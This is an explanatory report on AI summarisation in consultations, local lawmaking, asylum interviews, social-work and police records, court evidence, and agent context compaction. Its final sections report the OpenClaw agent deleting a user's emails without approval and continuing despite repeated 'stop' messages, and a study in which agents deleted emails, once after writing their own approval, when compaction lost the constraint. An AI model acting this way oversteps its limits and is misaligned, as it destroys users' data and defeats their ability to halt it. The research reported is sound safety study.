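They would therefore agree with Consult more than with each other even if its answers were mediocre. The actual figure of 65% suggests that they sometimes made the same change or doubted the same replies. The result is still useful, because two careful reviewers would have corrected most obvious mistakes in the same way and agreed with each other more. But it doesn't show how closely Consult would match people who hadn't seen its answers.

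The Department for Transport has run that kind of test on a separate tool, which it developed with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes blind tests, in which people and the tool analysed the same replies independently, and live pilots, in which people edited the tool's answers.

| Test | Did reviewers start from the tool's answers? | F1 for assigning themes |
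|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, live pilots | Yes | 0.93 |
| CAT, blind tests | No | 0.75 |

The two CAT tests used different questions, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.75 can't all be due to reviewers deferring to the tool. The department acknowledges that risk, which it calls anchoring bias. Even the blind score is respectable for a task people often disagree on. The tool generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on the questions where the department could compare the two.

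The Department for Transport estimates that its tool cuts the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50% to 70%. The tool also processes every reply, whereas human analysts sometimes read only a sample when a consultation is large.

### What happens to minority views

A reply can disappear from the result if no theme on the list fits it. In the Scottish test, both Consult and the reviewers could label a reply "Other" when it gave a relevant reason that the list didn't cover. Consult used the label 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. About a third of the times reviewers added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given". In those cases, Consult had recorded a person who gave an unusual reason as having given none.

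Not all 793 were lost opinions, because reviewers also used "Other" for general negativity, and sometimes by mistake when they had overlooked a suitable theme. They later found most of the missing themes in Consult's original, longer list. Those themes had dropped out when the tool and the officials shortened the list, before Consult assigned any themes to individual replies. Editing could also restore a distinction, as when officials split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic, such as age or disability.

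In the disability benefits test, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of the replies, or roughly 3,200. The Incubator takes this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. Consult didn't have that option, so the test couldn't show whether it had improved at noticing a missing theme. When the Incubator tested the rankings, it also left out themes with fewer than 5% of the replies to a question, because small changes in a count can move a rare theme several places. That was statistically sensible, but it means the ranking result doesn't cover a concern raised by 200 people out of 5,000.

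The Incubator checked whether the tool worked less well for disabled people. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of replies from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% of replies from those who didn't, and the F1 scores were also nearly the same. This is good evidence against bias by disability status, but it doesn't test whether the tool preserves unusual views, since disabled respondents disagree among themselves.

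Agreement was much lower at first on replies sent through a campaign website, where one question asked how losing a disability payment would affect the person's life. Two reviewers had an agreement score of about 0.48 with each other, and Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 with them. In a later round with one reviewer per reply, Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator finds this encouraging but doesn't explain the jump. Personal accounts may be hard to reduce to themes, in which case high agreement with a single reviewer is weak evidence that the themes are right.

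Alongside the main themes, the Department for Transport's tool extracts "golden insights", points that only a few people raised but that could matter for policy. This follows from the department's view that counts of replies can't represent the public, because people choose whether to reply, and that a common theme isn't necessarily an important one. An engineer's warning that a bridge can't carry the proposed traffic, for example, should matter even if no one else raises it.

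In the live pilots, the tool had already found 90% of the 749 golden insights on the final lists. But the reviewers started from its suggestions and read only a random sample of replies, which is a poor way to find rare points that the tool missed. If 1% of replies mention a point, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

For a point in one reply out of 1,000, the chance is about 90%. The blind tests give a better idea of what the tool misses, but they covered only main themes. The tool found 124 of the 165 that people had identified. About half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human lists, and the department did not determine how many of those were real themes that people had overlooked and how many were inventions. The same chance applies to people who build a list from a sample, so a tool that reads everything could still be the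 better way to find rare views.

### Asking the group whether the summary is right

In these evaluations, officials checked the themes, not the people who had replied. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to contest an account of their own views and trace it back to what they said. This is easiest while they are still together. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a product that records small group discussions on participants' phones and produces an analysis before they leave. They can then challenge it, as a committee corrects its minutes, but without waiting a month. The article gives no measurements, and participants may be as reluctant to object to the software's account as they are to a chair's.

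OpenAI's attempt to base rules on public views shows how much a conclusion can differ from participants' original answers when nobody checks it with them. The company's Model Spec describes how its AI models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt they were given, on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable. They also explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer to each prompt. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

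OpenAI then asked a model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The second method picked up subtler points. From one conversation, the researcher concluded that participants would want a model to infer suicidal intent from indirect signs, which the automated method missed. But the researcher's method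 would be hard to use with many more participants.

Someone or something has to infer a general rule from particular choices. A participant who prefers a blunt answer about a politician to a cautious one may want models to criticise politicians more freely, or she may just dislike long answers. Her explanation narrows the possibilities but may not show how she would feel about a rule that applies to millions of conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that it would have to ask people about the proposed change to find out, and that it did not do so.

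OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy and practical limits. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected others. The adopted changes are therefore the company's decisions, informed by public input, rather than the public's. They also drew on preferences that many participants shared, so they reflect little of the disagreement among participants. OpenAI published the participants' answers, so other researchers can test whether the same data would support different rules.

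### Local laws from a single prompt

Kingsland, Georgia, has about 20,000 residents. In December 2025 its city manager, Lee Spell, had heard talk of a data centre coming to the city, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations proposed in Georgia's DeKalb County and told ChatGPT: "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation by Steven Hsieh, found that ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and wrote and edited most of the final document, including standards for water and noise. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 the following March. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said he didn't know who had put it together.

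Hsieh had obtained all 1,974 sessions from Spell's ChatGPT account, covering November 2023 to September 2026. The sessions included other rules and policies that ChatGPT wrote from single prompts. According to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), the city passed an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT wrote it, changing only the contact details. Nobody told the council about the AI's role before its votes.

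Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. The AI Governance Institute contrasts this with ChatGPT sessions as short as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. But a session log only records time spent in ChatGPT. Spell could have read a draft for an hour afterwards, and the council members also had a chance to read it.

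The results are better evidence that the review fell short. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the ordinance referred to a zoning district that the city apparently doesn't have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one water fee that ChatGPT had written and called another a mistake. By May the city was considering a 90-day suspension of the ordinance. *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (News4Jax, 2026) quotes a city notice saying that "more work needs to be done", including on how the ordinance fitted the city's zoning rules. Apart from the drafting problems, *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell had not held the public hearing that state law required for the zoning decision. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

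### What the council intended

Minutes and lists of themes condense a long source, but ChatGPT expanded Spell's short prompts into pages of detailed rules. The usual check for faithfulness, which compares a text with its source, is little use here. Almost every provision of the anti-discrimination policy would count as an unsupported addition to the one-line request behind it, and nothing would count as missing, whether the policy was good or bad.

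The data centre ordinance is a mixed case because Spell also supplied DeKalb's text. A checker could sort its provisions into those Spell asked for, those taken from DeKalb and those ChatGPT added. Someone with authority could then accept or reject each addition. That would take longer than a minute, but far less time than drafting the ordinance from scratch.

Legally, the council enacted the words it voted for, and a developer would have had to obey them. It is harder to say what its members wanted. They probably wanted to limit the noise and water use of a data centre, and they trusted the city manager to have worked out the details. They probably didn't intend to refer to a zoning district that didn't exist.

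Councils faced this problem long before AI. Their members vote on texts that staff drafted or copied from another town, and don't always read them closely. But a human drafter can usually explain why a fee is set at a certain amount, and DeKalb's officials presumably had reasons for their own proposals. If ChatGPT supplied a figure and nobody considered it before the vote, there may be no reason for it, and a resident who asks what the council meant can get only an explanation that someone came up with afterward.

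The Georgia Municipal Association's *City Clerk Handbook* recommends having the city attorney review an ordinance before the council approves it, and calls this the most effective way to avoid later challenges to its meaning. Small cities may find that difficult. Spell often does work that an in-house lawyer would otherwise do, which is partly why ChatGPT appealed to him. Larger governments are also arguing about drafting with AI. In September 2026, WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* reported a dispute between two commissioners in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, over agenda items that one of them said AI had partly or fully drafted.

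Outsiders can trace Kingsland's ordinance back to a prompt only because Spell's account still held the sessions and he released them. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some cited legal privilege and refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. If Kingsland had followed the advice law firms give company boards and deleted its AI drafts after the vote, residents could not have told which provisions anyone had asked for.

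## Statements to officials, police and courts

An asylum seeker at an interview, a parent talking to a social worker and a witness to a robbery all give an account that somebody else writes down. The institution that keeps the account often then makes a decision about the person who gave it. That person may never see the written version, so a change in meaning can cause harm before they know about it.

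### How the Home Office summarises asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, interviews people who claim asylum and decides whether they can stay as refugees. The main interview is the applicant's chance to set out the whole case. Staff usually record it and type it up, and the transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The official who decides the claim may not have been at the interview.

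The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript for the official. It writes new text instead of marking the important passages in the transcript. According to Alsherif and Deen's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The legal test for asylum makes any shortening of the transcript risky. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the campaign group Open Rights Group published in March 2026, sets out the test's two stages. The official first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and whether they fear persecution because of it. The official then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would be persecuted if they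 returned. In a Court of Appeal ruling from 2000, Lord Justice Sedley held that "everything capable of having a bearing has to be given the weight" it is due, great or little. A summariser has to leave out most of the transcript, so it selects what is relevant, a judgement that the law gives to the official.

Officials judge whether an applicant is believable partly by looking for contradictions. Suppose an applicant says, "I think they were police, but it was dark," and the summary reads "Police detained the applicant." If he later says he never knew who took him, an official who relied on the summary could wrongly conclude that he had changed his story.

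### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials of the tool in 2024. Officials who had the summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The officials reported their own times, and the Home Office chose the two units because they were available, so the saving elsewhere could differ.

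Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not publish what the errors were or how serious they were.

This filtering weakens the pilot's most reassuring result. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from both groups, found similar quality, and blamed none of the failures on the tool. But the officials had worked only from summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the pilot can't show how unchecked summaries affect decisions.

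The legal opinion objects that the quality comparison seems to have looked only at whether the two groups reached similar outcomes. That appears to be a misreading, because the Home Office's scoring system also counts errors in how an official considered the claim. But the underlying complaint is sound, because the reviewers scored decisions and nobody reported how often a summary had missed a fact that mattered to the claim.

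Officials liked the tool but had reservations. Of the 26 who answered a survey, 77% thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey. In later interviews, none of the 11 officials believed that a summary had influenced a decision. That is weak evidence, since people are often unaware of what influences them.

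The designers left out source links to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials gave this as the reason they saved little time.

### What the legal opinion argues

The opinion describes the Home Office's apparent failure to tell applicants that it uses AI on their claims as "likely to be unlawful". It argues that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants, explain how it uses the tool and give them the summary. This is narrower than the conclusion Alsherif and Deen attribute to the opinion, that the tools themselves are likely unlawful.

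Most of the lawyers' other arguments depend on how officials behave. An official who relies on a summary that omits something important may have failed to consider relevant evidence, which is a ground for challenging the decision in court. If the summary is wrong, the decision may rest on a mistake of fact. The Home Office must also make reasonable enquiries before it decides, and the lawyers think it risks breaching that duty if it does not monitor the tool's accuracy. They also doubt that a process with unchecked summaries would be rigorous enough to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights when an applicant could face torture on return.

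The opinion is advice to a campaign group, based on public documents, and a court might disagree with it. It accepts that a tool that helped officials find every relevant fact faster would serve a legitimate aim. It asks why the Home Office did not choose one that indexes the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. An index can also miss a passage, but it directs the official to the applicant's own words.

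### The government's reply

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. The next day Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, answered a question in Parliament about inaccurate and incomplete summaries. He said that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that the department's routine quality checks cover whether an official considered every document submitted (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). In October a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and "cannot be used in isolation" (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026).

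If officials follow this rule, most of the opinion's objections are much weaker, though the complaint about not telling applicants stands. The lawyers doubt that officials will follow it, arguing that it is hard to see how the summaries would save time if officials read the whole transcript carefully in every case. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues more strongly that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of transcript review, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

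The 23 minutes saved could come from officials reading the transcript faster because they already knew the outline of the story, or equally from skimming it. Self-reported times can't distinguish the two. Officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, which would be useful to someone returning to a case after several weeks. The opinion recommends an audit trail of each step an official takes, which would help settle the question if it recorded which parts of the transcript they had opened.

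Reading the transcript is also different from checking the summary against it, and according to Alsherif and Deen, officials have no duty to check. An official could obey the minister's rule, miss a discrepancy on page 38 and go on using the summary as a guide to the case.

### Checks since the rollout

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, includes more recent figures from two MPs' questions to ministers and from freedom of information requests. Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate probably lay between 17% and 28%.

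Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or raised doubts, and 30 of these failed again. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that 22% or 15% of the sample was unfit for use, depending on the stage, compared with 9% in the pilot. Nearly half of the doubtful summaries did not fail the second review, which suggests that the standard leaves room for disagreement.

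The comparison with the pilot is shaky because the marking rules may have changed. In a reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office explained that a summary now fails if specialists consider it no use for getting to know a case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The marking form scores relevance separately, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a low relevance score. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information.

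The 22% figure therefore doesn't show how often the summaries omit something important. Omissions may be the bigger problem, as they were in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked. A summary could be consistent with the transcript in every sentence and still leave out the applicant's account of being tortured.

Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of summaries. That percentage assumes a total of around 70,000, estimated from the department's monthly caseload, because the Home Office has not released the real figure. A random sample of 203 is large enough to give a rough error rate whatever the total. The more serious consequence is that specialists never see most of the faulty summaries, so only the officials using them can catch the errors. Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, but according to Illingworth it received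 only seven reports in four months. If the failure rate is near 22%, officials must have either missed most of the faulty summaries or not reported them.

Applicants are in the best position to notice a missing fact, but the Home Office does not show them the summary, although they or their lawyers can obtain the transcript and the recording. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI.

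National figures do not yet show the promised speed. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions, only that saving minutes on a transcript need not shorten an applicant's wait.

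### The decisions officials made without it

Asylum decisions were often poor before the tool arrived. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office, reviewed them between June and December 2025. *An inspection of asylum casework* reports that only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 met the department's own standard, though the Home Office put the figure at 62%. Reviewers judged 6% unsatisfactory and probably wrong.

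Some of the damage happened in the interview itself. Interviews had a two-hour limit, and inspectors found cases where officials had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not explored important facts. Anything an applicant had no chance to say is missing from the transcript and therefore from any summary of it.

The inspection also gives reason to doubt that officials will always read everything. In a survey of 252 decision-makers, 84% believed that senior managers put quantity first, and only 2% that they put quality first. That pressure gives officials a strong incentive to stop at the summary. Fifteen percent had used AI tools other than the two approved ones, and inspectors found evidence that staff had misused Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. Withdrawing an approved tool might push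 some officials back to software that nobody monitors.

A hurried official can also miss a crucial sentence deep in a long transcript, and a good summary might draw attention to it. The most useful experiment would count how many important facts officials miss with and without the tool, but the Home Office has published no such experiment.

### Social workers' case records

Social workers keep records on children and adults who may need protection. Courts may rely on these records when deciding whether a child can stay with their parents, and some people ask to read their own files decades later. Many British councils now use software to transcribe visits and meetings and draft the records. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025.

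Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studied these tools and published its findings in February 2026. The researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most of the interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The rest were senior managers and outside experts, as Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, explained in a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

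Social workers told the researchers about serious errors they had caught in drafts, ranging from gibberish around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. If a false report of suicidal thoughts stayed in the record, colleagues might plan visits to the family around a risk that does not exist, or a lawyer might cite it as evidence that a parent can't cope. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's warning about "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" in official records.

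The interviewees were nonetheless enthusiastic. Some had cut the time they spent producing documents by half, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several could keep to normal working hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. The time saved matters because social workers spend only about 20% of their week with the people they support.

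These interviews show that the software can invent a report of suicidal thoughts and that a social worker can catch the error, but not how often such errors occur. The researchers did not compare drafts with recordings, and nobody knows how many documents the interviewees had produced. The same story could come from a tool that makes such an error once in 100 drafts or once in 10,000. People also remember alarming mistakes better than dull ones, and can't report the ones they missed. Measuring the rate would require an audit like the one Fox and colleagues carried out on clinical notes.

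Interviews are better suited to showing how widely practice varies. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a draft while others spent hours, and only some used the tools' summaries as well as their transcripts. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder to spot than an invented fact, because every sentence could be true. Social workers take full responsibility for the result, even though they can't test for a bias that shows only across hundreds of records.

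Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, gave a more favourable account in the same webinar. His staff reported saving up to nine hours a week in a pilot, and he believes their records have become more detailed and accurate. Every social worker must edit the draft and take ownership of it. Morgan said managers also check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. This check is worthwhile for people who will one day read their own files, but a manager who was not at the visit can judge a record's style more easily than its faithfulness to what happened. Morgan gave no error rates, so his view of accuracy rests on the impressions of people who chose the tool.

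### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some American police officers now use AI to draft reports, much as doctors use AI scribes to draft notes. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in gaps the software has marked, edits the text and signs it. The draft is based on audio, so it can't include what the officer saw unless somebody described it aloud.

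Prosecutors read the signed report when they decide whether to charge someone, and officers often reread their reports before testifying. A traditional report is the officer's own account, with the faults that Milne and colleagues found in police statements. A report that began as an AI draft mixes the officer's memory with a model's version of the audio. If it reads "the suspect became aggressive", a defence lawyer will want to know whether the officer remembered aggression or the model inferred it from raised voices. The draft may also have influenced what the officer remembers.

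Comparing the first draft with the signed report would show what the officer changed. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep first drafts. The D.C. Circuit addressed the same problem in FBI interviews by requiring the bureau to preserve agents' notes.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the software and which recordings it drew on. Each page of the report must disclose the use of AI, and the report must name the program. The officer signs to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The law does not treat a draft as the officer's statement, though the official report can count as one. The Supreme Court drew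 a similar line in *Palermo*.

Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires a police report written partly or wholly by generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. Police departments also need a policy on how they use the technology, but the law does not require them to keep the first draft.

A disclaimer warns the reader but doesn't identify which sentences came from the model. California's rules are more useful to a defendant because they preserve the recording, the draft and the final report, so they can be compared. But an overworked public defender may not have time to watch the footage for every case.

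### Why witnesses should use their own words

In most civil trials in England and Wales, a written statement replaces the account a witness would once have given aloud. The other side's lawyer then questions the witness about it. The court rules therefore require the statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. It must also separate what the witness knows first-hand from what they believe or have heard, and give the source of anything second-hand.

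These requirements protect the details that summaries tend to lose. A judge who reads "I think the light was red" can ask how sure the witness was and why. If the record says only "the light was red", the judge has no reason to ask, and a witness who hesitates under cross-examination may look dishonest when they were unsure all along. The attribution rule likewise keeps "my brother told me the light was red" from being recorded as "the light was red".

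The Supreme Court of New South Wales has applied this principle to AI in a practice note, SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025. Lawyers and witnesses may not use generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references, or to alter, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. The document must disclose that nobody used AI in these ways. The ban doesn't cover software that only transcribes speech or corrects spelling. A solicitor can therefore use an automatic transcript of an interview with a witness, but can't ask a chatbot to turn it into a statement.

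In an interim report in February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure in England and Wales, proposed that trial witness statements include a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate, alter or rephrase the evidence. The Council put the proposal out for consultation, and it would not be binding until the court rules changed.

One objection is that lawyers have always polished witness statements, so a ban on AI singles out one kind of editor. A ban could also disadvantage a witness who struggles to write and can't afford a solicitor. These objections have some force, but unlike a chatbot, a solicitor owes duties to the court and can explain why a sentence changed. A witness may also accept a chatbot's version just because it reads better than anything they would have written.

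### When a court accepts a summary as evidence

Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party prove the content of writings or recordings with a summary when there are too many to examine conveniently in court. For example, an accountant might summarise 40,000 invoices in a two-page table. The originals must be admissible, but nobody has to introduce them at trial.

In return, the party must make the originals or copies available to the other side at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order the party to bring them to court. The other side can then look for the invoice that the accountant left out. An AI summary of a large archive could in principle qualify on the same terms. The Home Office's summaries would currently fail this test because the applicant has the transcript but never sees the summary to compare with it.

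Despite the rule, a party must still show that a record is accurate. In *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality* (April 2026), an American judge refused to accept an AI-generated meeting transcript because nobody had shown that it was accurate. Under the federal rules, a party can usually meet that requirement with a witness who knows the record is genuine, or with evidence that the process behind it gives accurate results. For a meeting transcript, that could mean asking someone who was there to check it against the recording, if the recording still exists.

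## AI agents that work from a summary of their instructions

An AI agent that works from a summary of its instructions acts on the summary as soon as a model has written it, and the user may never see the text. The agent has no safeguard like the one in court, where a judge can refuse a transcript if nobody shows that it is accurate.

### How compaction works

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Some recent models can take about a million tokens, and many smaller ones about 130,000. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), a post by the makers of a coding agent called Pi, explains why agents run out of room. With every request, the agent's software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the result of each action. If the agent is reading an inbox, the conversation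 includes the text of every email. Eventually a request exceeds the limit and the model rejects it.

Compaction avoids this by replacing the conversation with a summary:

1. The software detects that the conversation is close to the limit.
2. It sends the conversation to a model, usually the one already doing the task, with an instruction to summarise it.
3. It removes the conversation and puts the summary in its place.
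4. The agent continues the task from the summary.

The agent now works from the summary, which is often its only record of what the user wanted. The main exceptions are the developer's standing instructions and any rule files that the software loads with each request, because these are separate from the conversation. A rule that the user types into the chat lasts only if the summary includes it.

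### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend. The best evidence is her own posts and screenshot, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". At 6:00 pm she asked from her phone what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going until she ran to its computer and shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

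Yue said that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". Her explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because the screenshot shows the agent's commands, not its summary. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

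Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages she sent after the deletions began. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the word "stop" on its own, but all of her messages contained other words.

### A controlled test of the inbox case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an inbox of 460 emails and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Its delete tool required no approval. They ran each of 20 sessions until the conversation passed 100,000 tokens and the software compacted it. They then continued each session five times, each with a different neutral prompt such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 continuations.

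The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. When the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The summary kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 continuations. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary lost it. These percentages are rough because the continuations came from only 20 sessions, but the difference is large.

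Restating the constraint didn't stop every deletion, and the reason is less obvious. In one case the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. The summaries may have contributed by changing the task. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary gave the goal as deleting promotional and spam emails. That goal conflicts with a restated ban on acting.

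### How often summaries keep side constraints

A side constraint is a user's instruction about how a task may be done. If a user asks an agent to email Sarah that they are running late, and to show them every draft before sending it, the email is the task and the approval of drafts is the side constraint. The constraint still applies to the next email. An agent that has lost it can still finish the task, so the user may not notice until an email has gone out without their approval.

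Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as using metric units or never opening files in a confidential folder. They added one constraint at a time to the first message of three kinds of long conversation and had several models summarise the conversations. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and it agreed with a human on all 50 examples that both judged.

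| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a constraints heading | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a constraints heading | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

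The conversations were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. The study's headline figure is that 17% of constraints survived on average. That average includes two simple methods that don't use a language model to write a summary and that kept almost nothing. One of them keeps only the last five turns. Without these two methods, the average is 23%, with about 9% for the three open models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini.

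The prompt with a constraints heading comes from Pi, and OpenClaw uses it too. It helped a lot in some settings but not in chat, where the researchers had combined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach the required length, so a rule in the first message came before hundreds of turns on other subjects.

Fewer constraints were lost when the conversation was shorter. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Summaries of longer conversations were only slightly longer, which left much less space for each detail. With the general prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 672 tokens about a 10,000-token conversation and 857 about one ten times as long. Compacting earlier might therefore help, but it would also mean compacting more often.

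The position of the constraint also mattered. With the constraints heading, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the first message of a tool-use conversation, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Wang and colleagues think this is because the instruction to summarise comes at the end, and models respond more reliably to text close to an instruction. When they halved the length of the conversation, retention from the first message rose to 59% while retention from the last barely changed, which fits their explanation. A careful user is likely to set out the rules in the first message, where retention was lowest.

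Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarization. With the general prompt, putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of a rule raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9.1% to 22.0%. Repeating the rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off by about 30 repetitions, which is too many to be practical.

### From a lost constraint to a broken one

Retention measures what is in the summary, which doesn't settle how the agent will behave. An agent might happen to follow a rule it has lost, or break one it still has. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave a model a situation in which the constraint applied, with one option that complied and one that didn't. They calculated effective retention from the share of compliant choices:

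Effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint added after the summary − compliance without the constraint)

A result of 0 means that the user might as well never have stated the constraint, and 1 means that compaction did no harm. In one test with six constraints, the model chose the compliant option 43.3% of the time when nobody had given it the constraint. It did so 49.3% of the time after compaction, and 97.0% of the time when the constraint appeared directly after the summary:

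(49.3 − 43.3) ÷ (97.0 − 43.3) = 6.0 ÷ 53.7 ≈ 0.11

Most of the compliance behind the raw figure of 49.3% would have happened anyway, so the figure overstates how many of the constraints still worked. Effective retention was only about 0.055 when the model could write its own reply or use tools instead of choosing between two options.

Models follow constraints less reliably in long conversations, even without compaction. With the whole conversation in view, including the constraint, the model complied 66.0% of the time, or 0.42 on the same scale. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies this problem separately, looking for cases where agents follow a safety rule in the latest message but overlook it when it appears earlier in the history.

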